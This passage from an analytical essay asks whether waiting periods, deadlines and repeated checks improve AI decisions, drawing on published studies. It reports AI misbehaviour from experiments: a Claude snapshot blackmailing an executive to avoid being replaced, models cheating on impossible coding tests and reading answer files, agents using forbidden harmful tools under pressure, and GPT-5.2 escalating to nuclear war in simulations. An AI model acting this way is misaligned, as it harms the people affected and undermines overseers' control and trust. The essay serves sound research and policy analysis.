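The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user tells the model how much Tylenol he has taken and asks for advice, and the researchers changed only the dose. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector grew stronger and the "calm" vector weaker.

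To find out whether a vector changes behaviour or merely accompanies it, the researchers steered the model. Steering means adding a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model runs:

steered activations = ordinary activations + strength × emotion vector

The prompt stays the same. A positive strength raises the pattern above the level the text would produce, and a negative strength lowers it.

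In one test, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail 22% of the time across a set of such scenarios, though the released model rarely does. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering the snapshot towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the rate to 72%, and steering it the other way cut the rate to 0%.

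The "desperate" vector also rose without steering. It spiked as the model reasoned that "only 7 minutes remain" and decided on blackmail, then returned to normal as the model resumed sending ordinary emails. In coding tasks with impossible requirements, it climbed with each failed attempt, spiked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the cheat had passed the tests. Anthropic also saw it rise during a long coding session when the model noticed how fast it was using its token budget. A cap on computation can therefore activate the same vector as an urgent sentence, at least if the model notices the cap.

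The size of the effect may vary greatly between models. *Gemotions*, an informal replication on Google's Gemma4-31B, found a blackmail rate of 86% without steering, 89% with desperation added and 82% with calm added. Both changes are in the expected direction but tiny compared with those in Claude, though the starting rate of 86% left little room for an increase.

### Emotions or situations

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross don't think these patterns deserve to be called emotions. When a person becomes afraid, her attention narrows, her decisions speed up and her body gets ready to act. These changes last longer than a reflex and fade as the situation resolves. Goldenberg and Gross argue that Claude's vectors influence the next words as any other feature of the context would, with no sustained shift in how the model handles what it reads afterwards. Whatever we call the patterns, if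 no shift is sustained, the model has nothing to calm down from by waiting. Anthropic's researchers agree on the facts. They found that the vectors are mostly "local", meaning that they represent whatever emotion is relevant to the text the model is producing or about to produce. While Claude writes a story, for example, they represent the character's emotions.

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the vectors may track situations rather than emotions. Human writers tend to describe people who are running out of options as desperate, so a vector built from stories about desperation would also pick up the lack of options. Peiris draws on Anthropic's published test results for a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one test, the model had to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" vector rose while the model made genuine attempts, dropped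 when it settled on a trivial trick and spiked briefly when it doubted that the trick would work. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose as it presented a wrong proof. According to Peiris, the "desperate" vector fell because the model had found a way forward, legitimate or not. But the result fits both readings, since a student may also feel relieved when she hands in a wrong proof.

A calmer model is not always safer. In the Mythos Preview tests, steering towards positive emotions made destructive actions more common, while steering towards negative ones made the model stop and reason. Turning down the "nervous" vector in Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased blackmail. Cleon and Diodotus disagreed about whether the Athenians judged better once they had cooled down, and the same question applies to calming a machine.

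Still, the blackmail experiment is good evidence that a model can be in a state that distorts its choices, judged by what its developer wants. Steering changed only that state, and the model chose blackmail far more often. If Peiris is right, the vector stands in for the model's representation of its situation, and it is this representation that distorts its choices.

### Models under a stated deadline

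Most users can't see a model's activations, but they can see how it behaves when told to hurry. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models as agents in 979 simulated scenarios involving computer security, biology, chemistry or AI systems that spread themselves. Each agent had a task and two tools, one safe and one forbidden, either of which was supposed to complete it. The instructions explicitly warned the agent about the harm the forbidden tool would do. The safe tool always returned an error, and the agent learned that the fault was elsewhere in the system, where it could not fix it.

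The agent had up to 12 turns to act, then up to 12 more after each of 12 increasingly intense messages pressuring it. The researchers counted a scenario as a failure if the agent used the forbidden tool even once. On average, the models failed 18.6% of scenarios before any pressure messages and had failed 46.9% by the highest level of pressure.

Time pressure alone gave 46.4%, near the middle of the six kinds of pressure, which ranged from 42.8% for offers of power to 49.0% for financial losses, so deadlines were not unusually dangerous. The time messages weren't purely about time, because as the deadline moved from more than six months away to less than an hour, they also described worse consequences of delay and closer monitoring, and came from more senior people. The agents were told to hurry, but they always had the same number of turns.

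A bigger problem with comparing 18.6% and 46.9% is that an agent at the highest pressure level has had up to 156 turns with a broken tool, while one that has seen no pressure messages has had at most 12. If pressure had no effect, and a model had the same chance *p* of using the forbidden tool in each of the 13 rounds, independently of the others, its chance of using it at least once would be 1 − (1 − *p*)¹³. For GPT-4o, which failed 4.7% of scenarios without pressure, this gives about 47%, close to the measured 46.1%.

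| Model | Failed with no pressure messages | Calculated failures after 13 rounds if pressure has no effect | Measured failures, all kinds of pressure | Measured failures, time pressure only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 25% | 10.5% | 12.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 38% | 12.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 47% | 46.1% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 39% | 77.8% | 80.2% |

The calculation overstates the effect of repetition, because a model that refuses to use a tool in one round will probably refuse in the next. It therefore shows only that we can't use the overall rise to measure how much harm pressure does, not that pressure is harmless. Of the 12 models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash clearly failed more often than the calculation predicts. It used the forbidden tool in 3.7% of scenarios before any pressure message and in about another 27% during the round after the first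 message, a jump that is hard to explain unless the message had an effect. With GPT-4o, more than 90% of the forbidden actions came immediately after a pressure message.

When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models answered no in more than 99% of cases. Whatever leads them to use it anyway is closer to temptation than to ignorance of the rule, so it at least resembles the problem that waiting periods address in people.

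### A deadline as the last turn

Deadlines had a larger effect in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 war games. Nine games were open-ended and 12 had a deadline. On each turn, both players chose from a ladder of actions that Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores. The median of GPT-5.2's highest scores in each game was 175 without a deadline, which means nuclear posturing, and 900 with one, which is above the threshold for threatening a strategic nuclear strike. Claude Sonnet 4's median was near 850 either way.

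The models had as much room to think under these deadlines as without them, since on every turn they still assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move before choosing their own. But the deadline revealed which turn would be the last. A player who is losing on the final turn has no later chance to recover and little reason to fear retaliation, so even a perfectly calm player might escalate. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and 75% of those with a deadline. If the aim was to win, the deadline improved its choices, but by escalating it made them worse for the people who would live in these countries.

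In one game, GPT-5.2 wrote on turn 13 that "time pressure risk biasing assessments toward worst-case interpretations". On turn 19 it chose an expanded nuclear campaign, and a random accident built into the simulation turned it into all-out war. If bias caused the escalation, noticing the danger beforehand didn't prevent it.

The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, such as a regime fighting for survival, from the open-ended games, which had scenarios such as a rising power challenging a declining one. Payne accepts that the effects of deadline and scenario can't be fully separated, but argues that each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios to make the deadline the likelier cause. A forced delay wouldn't help in any case, because the games count turns, and a player who waits a week before turn 19 still has the same number of turns left.

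### Pressed models that refer the decision upward

Pressure can also make models more cautious. *GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) gave models business dilemmas in which a company rule conflicts with a company goal. In one, a large customer will cancel unless the company builds a custom feature that company policy forbids. The model can follow the rule, break it or refer the decision to a superior. Some versions add pressure, such as an executive who privately promises to take full responsibility, or a bonus for keeping the customer.

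GPT-5 referred 31.3% of decisions upward without added pressure and between 54% and 72% with it, depending on the kind of pressure. People who faced the same dilemmas broke the rule 10.9% of the time without pressure, 20.1% when there was a personal reward for breaking it, and 33.4% when someone in authority encouraged it. GPT-5 and two other OpenAI models almost never broke a rule for a personal reward. Gemma 3, Qwen-3 and Phi-4 broke the rule in around 70% of cases even without added pressure.

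None of the pressures in GAIN is a deadline, so the result is about pressure in general, but it may help explain the failures in PropensityBench. Kawarada and colleagues let the models hand over to a superior without penalty. In PropensityBench, by contrast, an agent could keep trying a broken tool, give up for the round and get a sterner message, or use the forbidden tool. An agent with a permitted alternative may have less reason to break a rule, which would fit Peiris's observation that desperation falls once the model sees a path. A deadline could remove that alternative, for instance if the superior won't read the message until tomorrow.

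### Why an idle pause doesn't calm a model

All these percentages belong to particular models, released or tested between 2024 and early 2026, and later models may do better or worse. The case against pausing a model to calm it down doesn't depend on them. It rests on how language models compute:

1. Whatever pushes the model towards the bad choice is something it computes from its context.
2. An idle pause adds no text to the context, and the model does no computation while it lasts.
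3. When the model resumes, it therefore computes the same state as before, and the same probabilities for its next token.
4. So the pause makes the bad choice neither more nor less likely.

Premise 1 holds for any ordinary language model, whether the state is an emotion or a picture of the situation. A developer could make the premise false by building a model with an internal state that carries over between runs and fades with elapsed time. Retraining the model overnight on the day's conversations would also change its response, but the pause would no longer be idle because the developer would be using it for computation.

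Anthropic found that the vectors are local, so a model's desperation passes quickly, but only as the text moves on, which it doesn't do while the model is paused. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector weakened once the model was writing ordinary emails. If an operator had instead paused the model just after it wrote "only 7 minutes remain" and restarted it the next morning, those words would still be the last thing in its context, and the vector would be as strong as it was the night before.

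In the ultimatum game, a ten-minute wait changed the players, who either cooled down or thought the offer over. A paused model can do neither, because it has no adrenaline to clear and doesn't think while it is paused.

The conclusion is about probabilities, because the software picks tokens partly at random and a model can choose differently the second time. If an operator paused 100 runs of the early Claude snapshot overnight before resuming them, we should still expect about 22 cases of blackmail. Repeating a run immediately gives the same chance of a good outcome as repeating it the next day, so if a run goes badly on Monday and a repeat goes well on Tuesday, the delay doesn't explain the improvement.

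### Agents that keep notes or see the clock

The second premise often fails in practice, because many agents do come back to a different context. Some keep notes from one session to the next. Suppose a purchasing agent spends Monday arguing with a supplier who threatens to cut off deliveries, then writes itself a summary. On Thursday it starts again with only that summary. If the summary reads "supplier wants payment by Friday; dispute over two invoices", the agent will probably be calmer than it was on Monday. If it reads "supplier is hostile, we are about to lose everything", the agent may be no calmer. Any calming comes from the rewriting, so restarting from the same summary a minute after writing it would have had the same effect.

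Software can also make notes fade. In Payne's war games, each model's memory of its opponent gave recent moves more weight than distant ones, except that major betrayals stayed prominent however long ago they happened. That memory faded with the number of turns, but a developer could just as easily delete an agent's notes after 30 days. Elapsed time itself would then calm the agent, much as it calms a person, but on a schedule the developer chose. Unless the old notes were needed for something else, the developer could delete them immediately instead of waiting.

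Showing a model the time creates a different problem. If the model that had seven minutes left waits three minutes and then sees the clock, it has four minutes left. A person's deadline also gets closer while she waits, but she may cool down in the meantime, and the model does not. If it waits ten minutes, the deadline has passed, and it may drop the blackmail as pointless or conclude that there is nothing left to lose.

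Models learn from human writing, in which people often see things differently after a night's sleep, so a model given a date three days later might continue the text as a calmer person would. An experimenter could test this by changing only the date and comparing the model's choices. If it worked, the effect would come from the date rather than the wait, and an operator could get much the same result at once by telling the model to decide as it would after three days' reflection.

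### Removing the deadline or starting a fresh copy

If changing the text can calm a model, an operator could edit the context instead of waiting. The operator could delete the urgent sentence, or give the case to a fresh copy of the model that has not seen the argument so far. Either takes seconds, but neither is quite equivalent to waiting, because a person who has calmed down still knows all the facts, while a model given less text may not.

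Deleting a deadline can remove information the agent needs. A hospital's agent with seven minutes to find blood for a patient must know about the time limit. In such cases, the operator can remove the threats and shouting but still state the time limit plainly. This may not be enough if the model is reacting more to its situation than to the wording. Alex would still be facing replacement and would still know about the affair even if the emails were polite.

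A fresh copy that reads the whole history will compute the same state as the old one, so it has to start from a summary instead. The old copy is a poor choice to write that summary, since it may pass on its distorted view and a reader may not be able to tell. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model towards desperation in the coding tests, it cheated more often, but in some cases its reasoning still read as composed and methodical. Reducing "calm" also increased cheating, but there the model's output included outbursts in capital letters. A person or program that checks only the tone of a summary would notice outbursts like these but miss a distortion written in a composed tone.

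The opening rounds of PropensityBench give a rough idea of how a fresh copy might behave, because the agent had the task, the warning and the broken tool but no history of pressure messages. Gemini 2.0 Flash used the forbidden tool in 3.7% of scenarios at that stage, compared with 77.8% by the end, so an operator who replaced the agent after each round might avoid a good deal of harm. But the safe tool would still be broken, so a copy could finish the task only by using the forbidden one, and an operator who kept starting fresh copies until one succeeded would be selecting for a copy that did so. It would be safer to let the agent report that it can't do the task and have someone fix the tool.

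## Error: whether a machine decides worse when hurried

People make more mistakes when they have to decide quickly. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, finds the same pattern in insects, rodents and primates. *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* gives the usual explanation, which is that uncertain evidence takes time to absorb, so a fast answer rests on less of it. *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads* describes an experiment in which people took 2.27 seconds on average to decide and were right 67.4% of the time, and the slower ones tended to be more accurate. These results concern decisions made in seconds, while waiting periods last for days. To apply them to waiting periods, we have to assume that someone given three days will spend some of that time looking for her mistakes.

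A machine might decide worse when its computation is capped, when its prompt is worded urgently, or when circumstances change while it computes. Each possibility needs its own evidence. Pressure can also lead models to break rules, as it did with Gemini 2.0 Flash, but a model can get the answer wrong without breaking any rules.

### Less computation

Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, had Claude models supervise a simulated laboratory. The model sees between one and five noisy measurements of a sample and must accept it, reject it or ask to continue working on it. Accepting a good sample earns 1 point, accepting a bad one loses 1 point, and rejecting earns almost exactly nothing. The simulation has only 42 possible hidden states, so the researchers could calculate the best action for every sample and score the model by how far it fell short:

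expected loss = expected value of the best action − expected value of the model's action

If a sample is 90% likely to be good, for example, accepting it is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so a model that rejects it has an expected loss of 0.8.

Over 1,200 decisions with no deadline, Claude Haiku 5.5 lost 0.268 per decision when it had to answer directly and 0.057 when it could reason first. Most of the loss came from asking to continue when it should have accepted. The prompt included the cutoff and the length of each action but didn't include the fact that the decision was final, so the model had to work out that no time remained for more work. Without reasoning, Haiku often made this mistake, which accounted for 0.189 of the loss per decision. Reasoning reduced that to 0.043, and reduced the loss from all other mistakes from 0.079 to 0.014.

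Barazandeh and colleagues detected no further gain when they raised Haiku's effort setting from low to medium or high, and a change of more than about 0.02 in either direction is unlikely. They also detected no benefit from reasoning in Claude Sonnet 5.5, which lost 0.062 without it and 0.047 with it. Sonnet did about as well without reasoning as Haiku did with it, though on different samples. How much a cap on computation harms decisions therefore depends on the model, and a stronger model may lose little on decisions of this kind.

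Averages can hide the cases where reasoning matters most. In a separate comparison, the researchers selected hard decisions, where two obvious rules, going by the latest quality reading and going by the average of all the readings, both give the wrong answer. Haiku and Sonnet, answering directly, were right only 17–28% of the time. Guessing between accept and reject would have been right half the time, so the models were presumably misled by the same surface clues as the rules. Claude Opus 5.5, which reasoned first, was right 88% of the time, but it is also a stronger model, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Among decisions not selected for difficulty, only 2.5% were this hard.

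A model can decide less accurately with a little reasoning than with none. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) tested four openly available models on questions such as whether a message is phishing, with limits of 128 to 2,048 reasoning tokens. DiffusionGemma was right 69.7% of the time with no reasoning and 56.3% of the time with up to 128 tokens, perhaps because the limit cut it off before it finished reasoning. Larger limits raised accuracy in all four models. A bank that allows its model 200 tokens of reasoning per loan application might get better decisions by allowing 2,000 or by turning reasoning off.

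Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, stopped models at different points in their reasoning about mathematics and programming problems. In general, the later they stopped a model, the more often it was right. Models stopped very early often kept reasoning inside their answers, which could become ten times as long. An operator who caps only the reasoning may therefore save less time than expected.

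Reasoning can also change how sure a model is. In Chen and colleagues' tests, 2,048 tokens of reasoning raised Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy from 70.2% to 75.6%, but raised its average confidence in its chosen answer from 81.4% to 97.4%. If the model passed uncertain cases to a person, that person would see fewer of its mistakes. By contrast, *FutureSim* (2026) reports that GPT 5.5's probabilities for world events were extremely poor without reasoning and improved as it reasoned more. The results may differ because GPT 5.5 could reason about which probability to write down, whereas Chen and colleagues read Qwen's confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible answer tokens.

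### When longer reasoning does harm

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant statements about probabilities to very easy questions, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of them right with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% when it reasoned at length. It sometimes considered the simple answer, then tried to use the irrelevant numbers anyway. The researchers also had DeepSeek R1 answer each question five times and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. On questions with five irrelevant statements, accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest.

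Gema and colleagues designed these questions to make long reasoning fail, and they found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests. But real case files are full of irrelevant details, and a model that tries to use everything in a loan application could go wrong in the same way.

Longer reasoning can also lead a model to accept someone else's mistake. In *SLMJury* (2026), a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, marked worked solutions to mathematics problems. On one set of problems, its accuracy fell from 96% with a limit of 10 tokens to 85.5% with a limit of 8,192. With the higher limit, it tended to follow plausible steps to the wrong answer instead of checking that answer independently. Another small model, Qwen3-4B, gained 23 percentage points from longer reasoning when it had to work out whom a pronoun referred to, so the effect depends on the task.

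Results from newer models are harder to interpret. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models at several effort settings and found that higher effort often solved more tasks overall. But on a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 at high effort and 73 at the next higher setting. It failed eight tasks it had solved at high effort and solved five it had failed. The researchers ran each task only once per setting, and when they repeated a different set of tasks four times, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce. The net loss of three tasks is therefore weak evidence that the extra reasoning did harm, and it gives no sign that the reasoning helped.

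Some of the apparent benefit of higher effort also came from looking up the answer. The files for one set of programming tasks included the official fix, which GPT-5.6-sol read in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the fix and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reports that six models did 41–74% of their reasoning after their measured accuracy had peaked, and that accuracy had fallen by 6 to 13 percentage points by the end. Most of the later steps changed nothing. Some of the measured loss may come from picking the best point in hindsight, since a noisy curve usually peaks above its final value. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra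 computation helps when it produces different relevant attempts and there is a reliable way to choose between or combine them, not through length itself.

### Being told to hurry

Telling a model to hurry doesn't limit how much it can reason, so any harm has to come from how it responds to being told. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, asked six models 2,017 questions, with and without an added sentence asking for a quick answer. On easy questions about everyday science and school mathematics, the added sentence changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the models used about a tenth fewer tokens on average. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, accuracy barely changed in one model and rose in the other five.

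| Model | Accuracy on GPQA, ordinary prompt | Accuracy on GPQA, urgent prompt | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 28.1% | 28.3% | −1.7% |
| Qwen 7B | 33.9% | 34.3% | −7.8% |
| Llama 70B | 49.0% | 49.3% | −6.7% |
| Qwen 72B | 48.2% | 52.1% | −8.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 70B | 33.8% | 38.0% | −0.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 59.5% | 62.4% | −7.5% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that urgency may have made the models reason more efficiently, with fewer chances to make mistakes. This doesn't explain the DeepSeek model's result well, since it gained the most accuracy while cutting its tokens by less than 1%. The hard set has only 198 questions, so a gain of four percentage points is about eight questions and may be partly luck. All six models are also old, dating from 2024 or early 2025, and none is commercial.

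A request to hurry can reduce accuracy more when it arrives in the middle of the reasoning. Wu and colleagues let models begin a problem and then inserted a request to answer faster. On easy problems, the models generally shortened their reasoning with little loss of accuracy. On competition mathematics and programming problems, some stopped reasoning at once and gave a wrong answer. The researchers call this failure panic and say it accounts for more than 90% of the new errors. The models in Wang and colleagues' experiment, by comparison, usually trimmed their reasoning only a little. This suggests that urgent words reduce accuracy mainly when they make a model cut its reasoning too short, which an operator can look for by counting tokens.

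Models don't reliably match their reasoning to the time available. *Engagement Process* (2026) tested versions of the model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, each given with a token budget and an urgent instruction. Training that rewarded only correct answers did not reliably teach the model to adjust to the budget, but training that also required it to stay within the budget did. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), models negotiating against a clock reached more deals when each turn included a vague reminder to be urgent than when it included the number of seconds left. Reaching a deal isn't the same as getting an answer right, but the result suggests that a model can respond more to urgent wording than to the time it has.

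### A world that moves on

When a decision has a real deadline, someone has to choose beforehand a fallback, the action the system takes if no valid decision arrives in time. In the simulated laboratory, the fallback is to reject the sample. Real laboratories face similar time limits, and Barazandeh and colleagues mention one reaction that must stop after 35 seconds.

An answer is then worth only what it adds to the fallback. A rejection adds nothing, because the laboratory would have rejected the sample anyway. Barazandeh and colleagues had Haiku accept or reject 1,200 new samples, recorded how long each answer took, and calculated the effect of a 2.1-second deadline. When Haiku could reason, 45% of its answers would have met the deadline. On average, those answers were worth 0.051 more than rejecting, while the late ones would have been worth 0.251 more, about five times as much.

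This makes it easy to overestimate a slow model. Suppose its answers gain 0.2 on average over the fallback and half arrive in time. Multiplying the two gives a predicted gain of 0.1 per decision. But if on-time answers gain 0.05 and late ones 0.35, the average is still 0.2, and the deadline discards all the late ones. The delivered gain is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, a quarter of the prediction. In general:

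overestimate = share on time × share late × (average gain of late answers − average gain of on-time answers)

In the example, this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075. For Haiku, it is 0.4525 × 0.5475 × 0.2002, or about 0.050. Multiplying the averages predicts a gain of 0.073 per decision, but the model's actual gain was 0.023.

The late answers also used more reasoning. About 96% of the on-time answers used no reasoning tokens, while the late ones used a median of 225. Answers with more than 400 reasoning tokens were worth 0.526 on average, and none met the deadline. The experiment can't show whether reasoning made these answers valuable or Haiku reasoned more about samples where it had more to gain. When the researchers tried 300 new samples, the pattern held: answers that met the deadline gained 0.066 on average, and those that missed it would have gained 0.206.

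The choice of fallback determines which late answers do harm. If the laboratory rejects by default, it may lose a good sample when an "accept" comes late. Barazandeh and colleagues also scored the same answers as if the laboratory accepted by default, and lateness did far more harm. The Brady Act's default was also to accept. A dealer could hand over the gun after five business days even if the police had not replied, so the late answers that mattered were refusals. People can choose a fallback well in advance and take as long as they like, so a good one brings some slow deliberation into a fast decision.

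An operator can also request a quick answer and a reasoned one at the same time, and use the quick one if the reasoned one is late. When Barazandeh and colleagues tried this on recorded answers, it beat the better of the two modes by 0.0077 per decision, averaged over five deadlines, but a live trial was inconclusive.

A busy computer can make answers late even if the deadline stays the same. Barazandeh and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56 on a single graphics processor running Qwen3-8B. The processor produced three times as many tokens per second in total, but each answer took longer, and the share of reasoned answers that arrived within 45 seconds fell from 79.2% to 1.4%.

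A model that answers slowly can do much worse in a video game that doesn't pause for its decisions. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds to reply, with Jev, which chooses from a list of options in about half a second and writes no text. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six types of game when the games paused for each decision, but when they kept running, it averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. GPT-6.1-sol's slow reasoning was still useful between games, when it studied Jev's failures and wrote instructions that raised Jev's average to 24.19.

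Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, distinguish logic errors, where the model makes a bad move, from real-time errors, where the world changes before the model moves. In their version of Frogger, the frog makes a logic error if it steps in front of a car it could have seen coming, and a real-time error occurs if a car hits it while the model is still reasoning. They trained Qwen3-4B in three ways and tested it on round trips across the road. The cars moved each time the model had produced a set number of tokens, so a smaller number meant more time pressure.

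| How the model trained | Tokens before the cars move | Real-time errors | Logic errors | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game waited for it | 400 | 50.8% | 0% | 49.2% |
| The game waited for it | 50 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A cap forced it to act before the cars moved | 400 | 0% | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| A cap forced it to act before the cars moved | 50 | 0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| The game kept running and gradually sped up | 400 | 3.4% | 2.0% | 94.6% |
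| The game kept running and gradually sped up | 50 | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |

The model trained on a game that waited for each move made no bad moves in these tests, but it never won at the fastest speed. With a cap on its reasoning, the model always moved in time, but often badly. Training in a game that kept running while it reasoned taught it to judge when to stop, so a model's trouble with a live clock comes partly from its training. This was a small model in a simple game, and larger models may need less training or a different kind.

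Speed alone isn't enough for good decisions either. Chen and colleagues tested agents in 127 simulated environments. Some, such as driving, kept running while a model decided, for as long as that model usually took to respond. The four smallest of the fast decision models succeeded at most 3.1% of the time, compared with 32.9% for Gemma-4-31B, a general language model. The right balance between speed and decision quality depends on the task. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that small, quick models could do well in the fighting game Street Fighter, but in simulated share trading they often misread the market and lost the advantage of their speed.

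### From more computation to a forced delay

Even if more computation often helps, making machines wait by law is justified on that ground only if they use the extra time to compute more. Haiku often left much of its time unused. The prompts for those 1,200 samples allowed 60 seconds, yet nearly half of Haiku's answers arrived within 2.1 seconds, almost all of them without any reasoning. In a later check on Haiku and Opus, stating the true, shorter deadline in the prompt changed the value of the answers that arrived in time by an estimated 0.02 at most, though the uncertainty allows for a larger effect.

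An operator could use the waiting time to make the model reason more, but many decisions would need very little of that time. At 100 tokens a second, a model could generate about 26 million tokens in three days, and the 2,048 tokens that improved Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy would take about 20 seconds. In the laboratory simulation, Opus's answers to prompts that allowed 60 seconds were worth 0.454 per decision. Perfect decisions would have been worth 0.476, so waiting longer could have added at most 0.022. GPT 5.5's forecasts in *FutureSim* improved most when it went from no reasoning to some, then levelled off at the higher settings.

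Larger decisions may need far more time. A model that examines a 1,500-page bill might have hours of useful work to do, and a rule requiring an answer within a minute would cause errors. The time needed depends on the bill and the hardware, so a fixed three-day wait would match it only by coincidence. Operators can also shorten it by running copies of the model in parallel. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes choosing among the finished answers by a vote or a check.

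A better argument for forced delay is that it would change the operator's incentives. Banks that compete to approve loans in seconds have a reason to cap their models' reasoning. If no approval could take effect for a day, a bank would gain no advantage over its rivals by deciding in two seconds instead of two minutes. But a delay of a few minutes would remove most of that advantage too, and banks might still cap reasoning to save money, however long the law made them wait. Sun and colleagues found that, on tasks a model could solve at every effort setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

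A forced delay can cause errors if circumstances change during the wait. If a laboratory with a 35-second deadline had to wait a minute before acting on each answer, every answer would be too late and every decision would come from the fallback. Similarly, if an agent decides to sell shares while the price is falling, that decision may no longer be right when the sale goes through.

A regulator could require a minimum amount of reasoning, but an operator could meet that rule with useless tokens, and longer reasoning can reduce accuracy, as it did when Opus 4 counted fruit. A safer rule would make operators test their models on past decisions with known answers, at several effort settings, and use the setting that makes the fewest serious mistakes. Where a program can reliably check each result, the operator can start at the lowest setting and raise it only after a failure. In Sun and colleagues'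 tests, this solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest setting. Loan decisions can't be checked this way, because nobody knows when the decision is made whether the borrower will repay.

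## Second readings: whether checking again catches a machine's mistakes

Requiring several readings of a bill makes legislators look at it again and also makes them wait. An operator can have a model check a decision five times in five minutes, so for machines we can ask separately what repetition adds and what waiting adds.

### The case for a second chamber

James Madison probably wrote numbers 62 and 63 of *The Federalist Papers*, two essays published in 1788 in favour of ratifying the US Constitution. The essays defend the Senate on different grounds. Number 62 argues that a second chamber "doubles the security to the people", because anyone plotting against them would have to corrupt two bodies instead of one. This protection comes from requiring a second body to agree, so it would work even if both chambers voted on the same afternoon. The argument in number 63 depends on time passing,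 because the senate would hold back an angry public until reason returned. Such a body, the essay argues, might have spared the Athenians the disgrace of decreeing for the same citizens "the hemlock on one day and statues on the next".

Having a second body repeat a review protects people only if the two bodies fail in different ways. Madison wanted the two chambers of a legislature to differ as much as possible, because he thought plots would become less likely in proportion to the "dissimilarity in the genius of the two bodies", meaning their character. He was writing about corruption, but the same condition applies to honest mistakes. Bentham defended repeated readings, yet according to Law & Liberty's *Blind Tradition?* he thought a second chamber useless at best if it represented the same people as the first. James Wilson, another framer of the Constitution, held that two chambers are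 better than one even then. Whether Wilson or Bentham is right depends on whether the two chambers notice different things.

A second reading also catches mistakes only if the second body examines the bill. Brown and Garlick (2023) argue that state legislators with few resources trust the other chamber to have vetted its own bills, so each chamber passes the other's bills with little scrutiny. Requiring two decisions also stops good laws as well as bad ones. Saul Levmore, whose 1992 article asked when two decisions are better than one, is among the scholars who count gridlock as a main drawback.

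### How many errors survive repeated checks

Suppose a machine makes 100 decisions and 10 of them are wrong. A single check catches 60% of the errors on average, and someone corrects every error it catches. If a check misses a particular error with probability *m*, then *n* checks all miss it with probability *m*ⁿ, so the number of errors left depends on how *m* varies from one error to another. The 60% average is the same in every column of this table.

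| Number of checks | Errors left if every error is equally easy to catch | Errors left if a quarter are invisible and each check catches 80% of the rest | Errors left if each check catches 25% of one half and 95% of the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.3 |

When every error is equally easy to catch, an error that one check misses is no more likely than any other to get past the next. The checks are therefore independent, and five of them remove nearly all the errors. If a quarter of the errors are invisible to every checker, that quarter will remain however many checks the operator adds.

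An operator who runs one check can't tell which column applies. Two checks would show that some errors are harder to catch than others, but not whether any are impossible for this kind of check to catch. Those would need a different kind of checker, while repeating the same check will eventually catch the rest.

The table also leaves out false alarms. If each check rejects 5% of the 90 good decisions, independently of the other checks, one check rejects 4.5 and five reject about 20. Extra checks are therefore worth adding only while they still find errors.

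### Models that review their own answers

The easiest way to get a second reading is to ask the model to review its own answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that models at the time could not improve their reasoning this way without outside feedback, such as the result of running a program.

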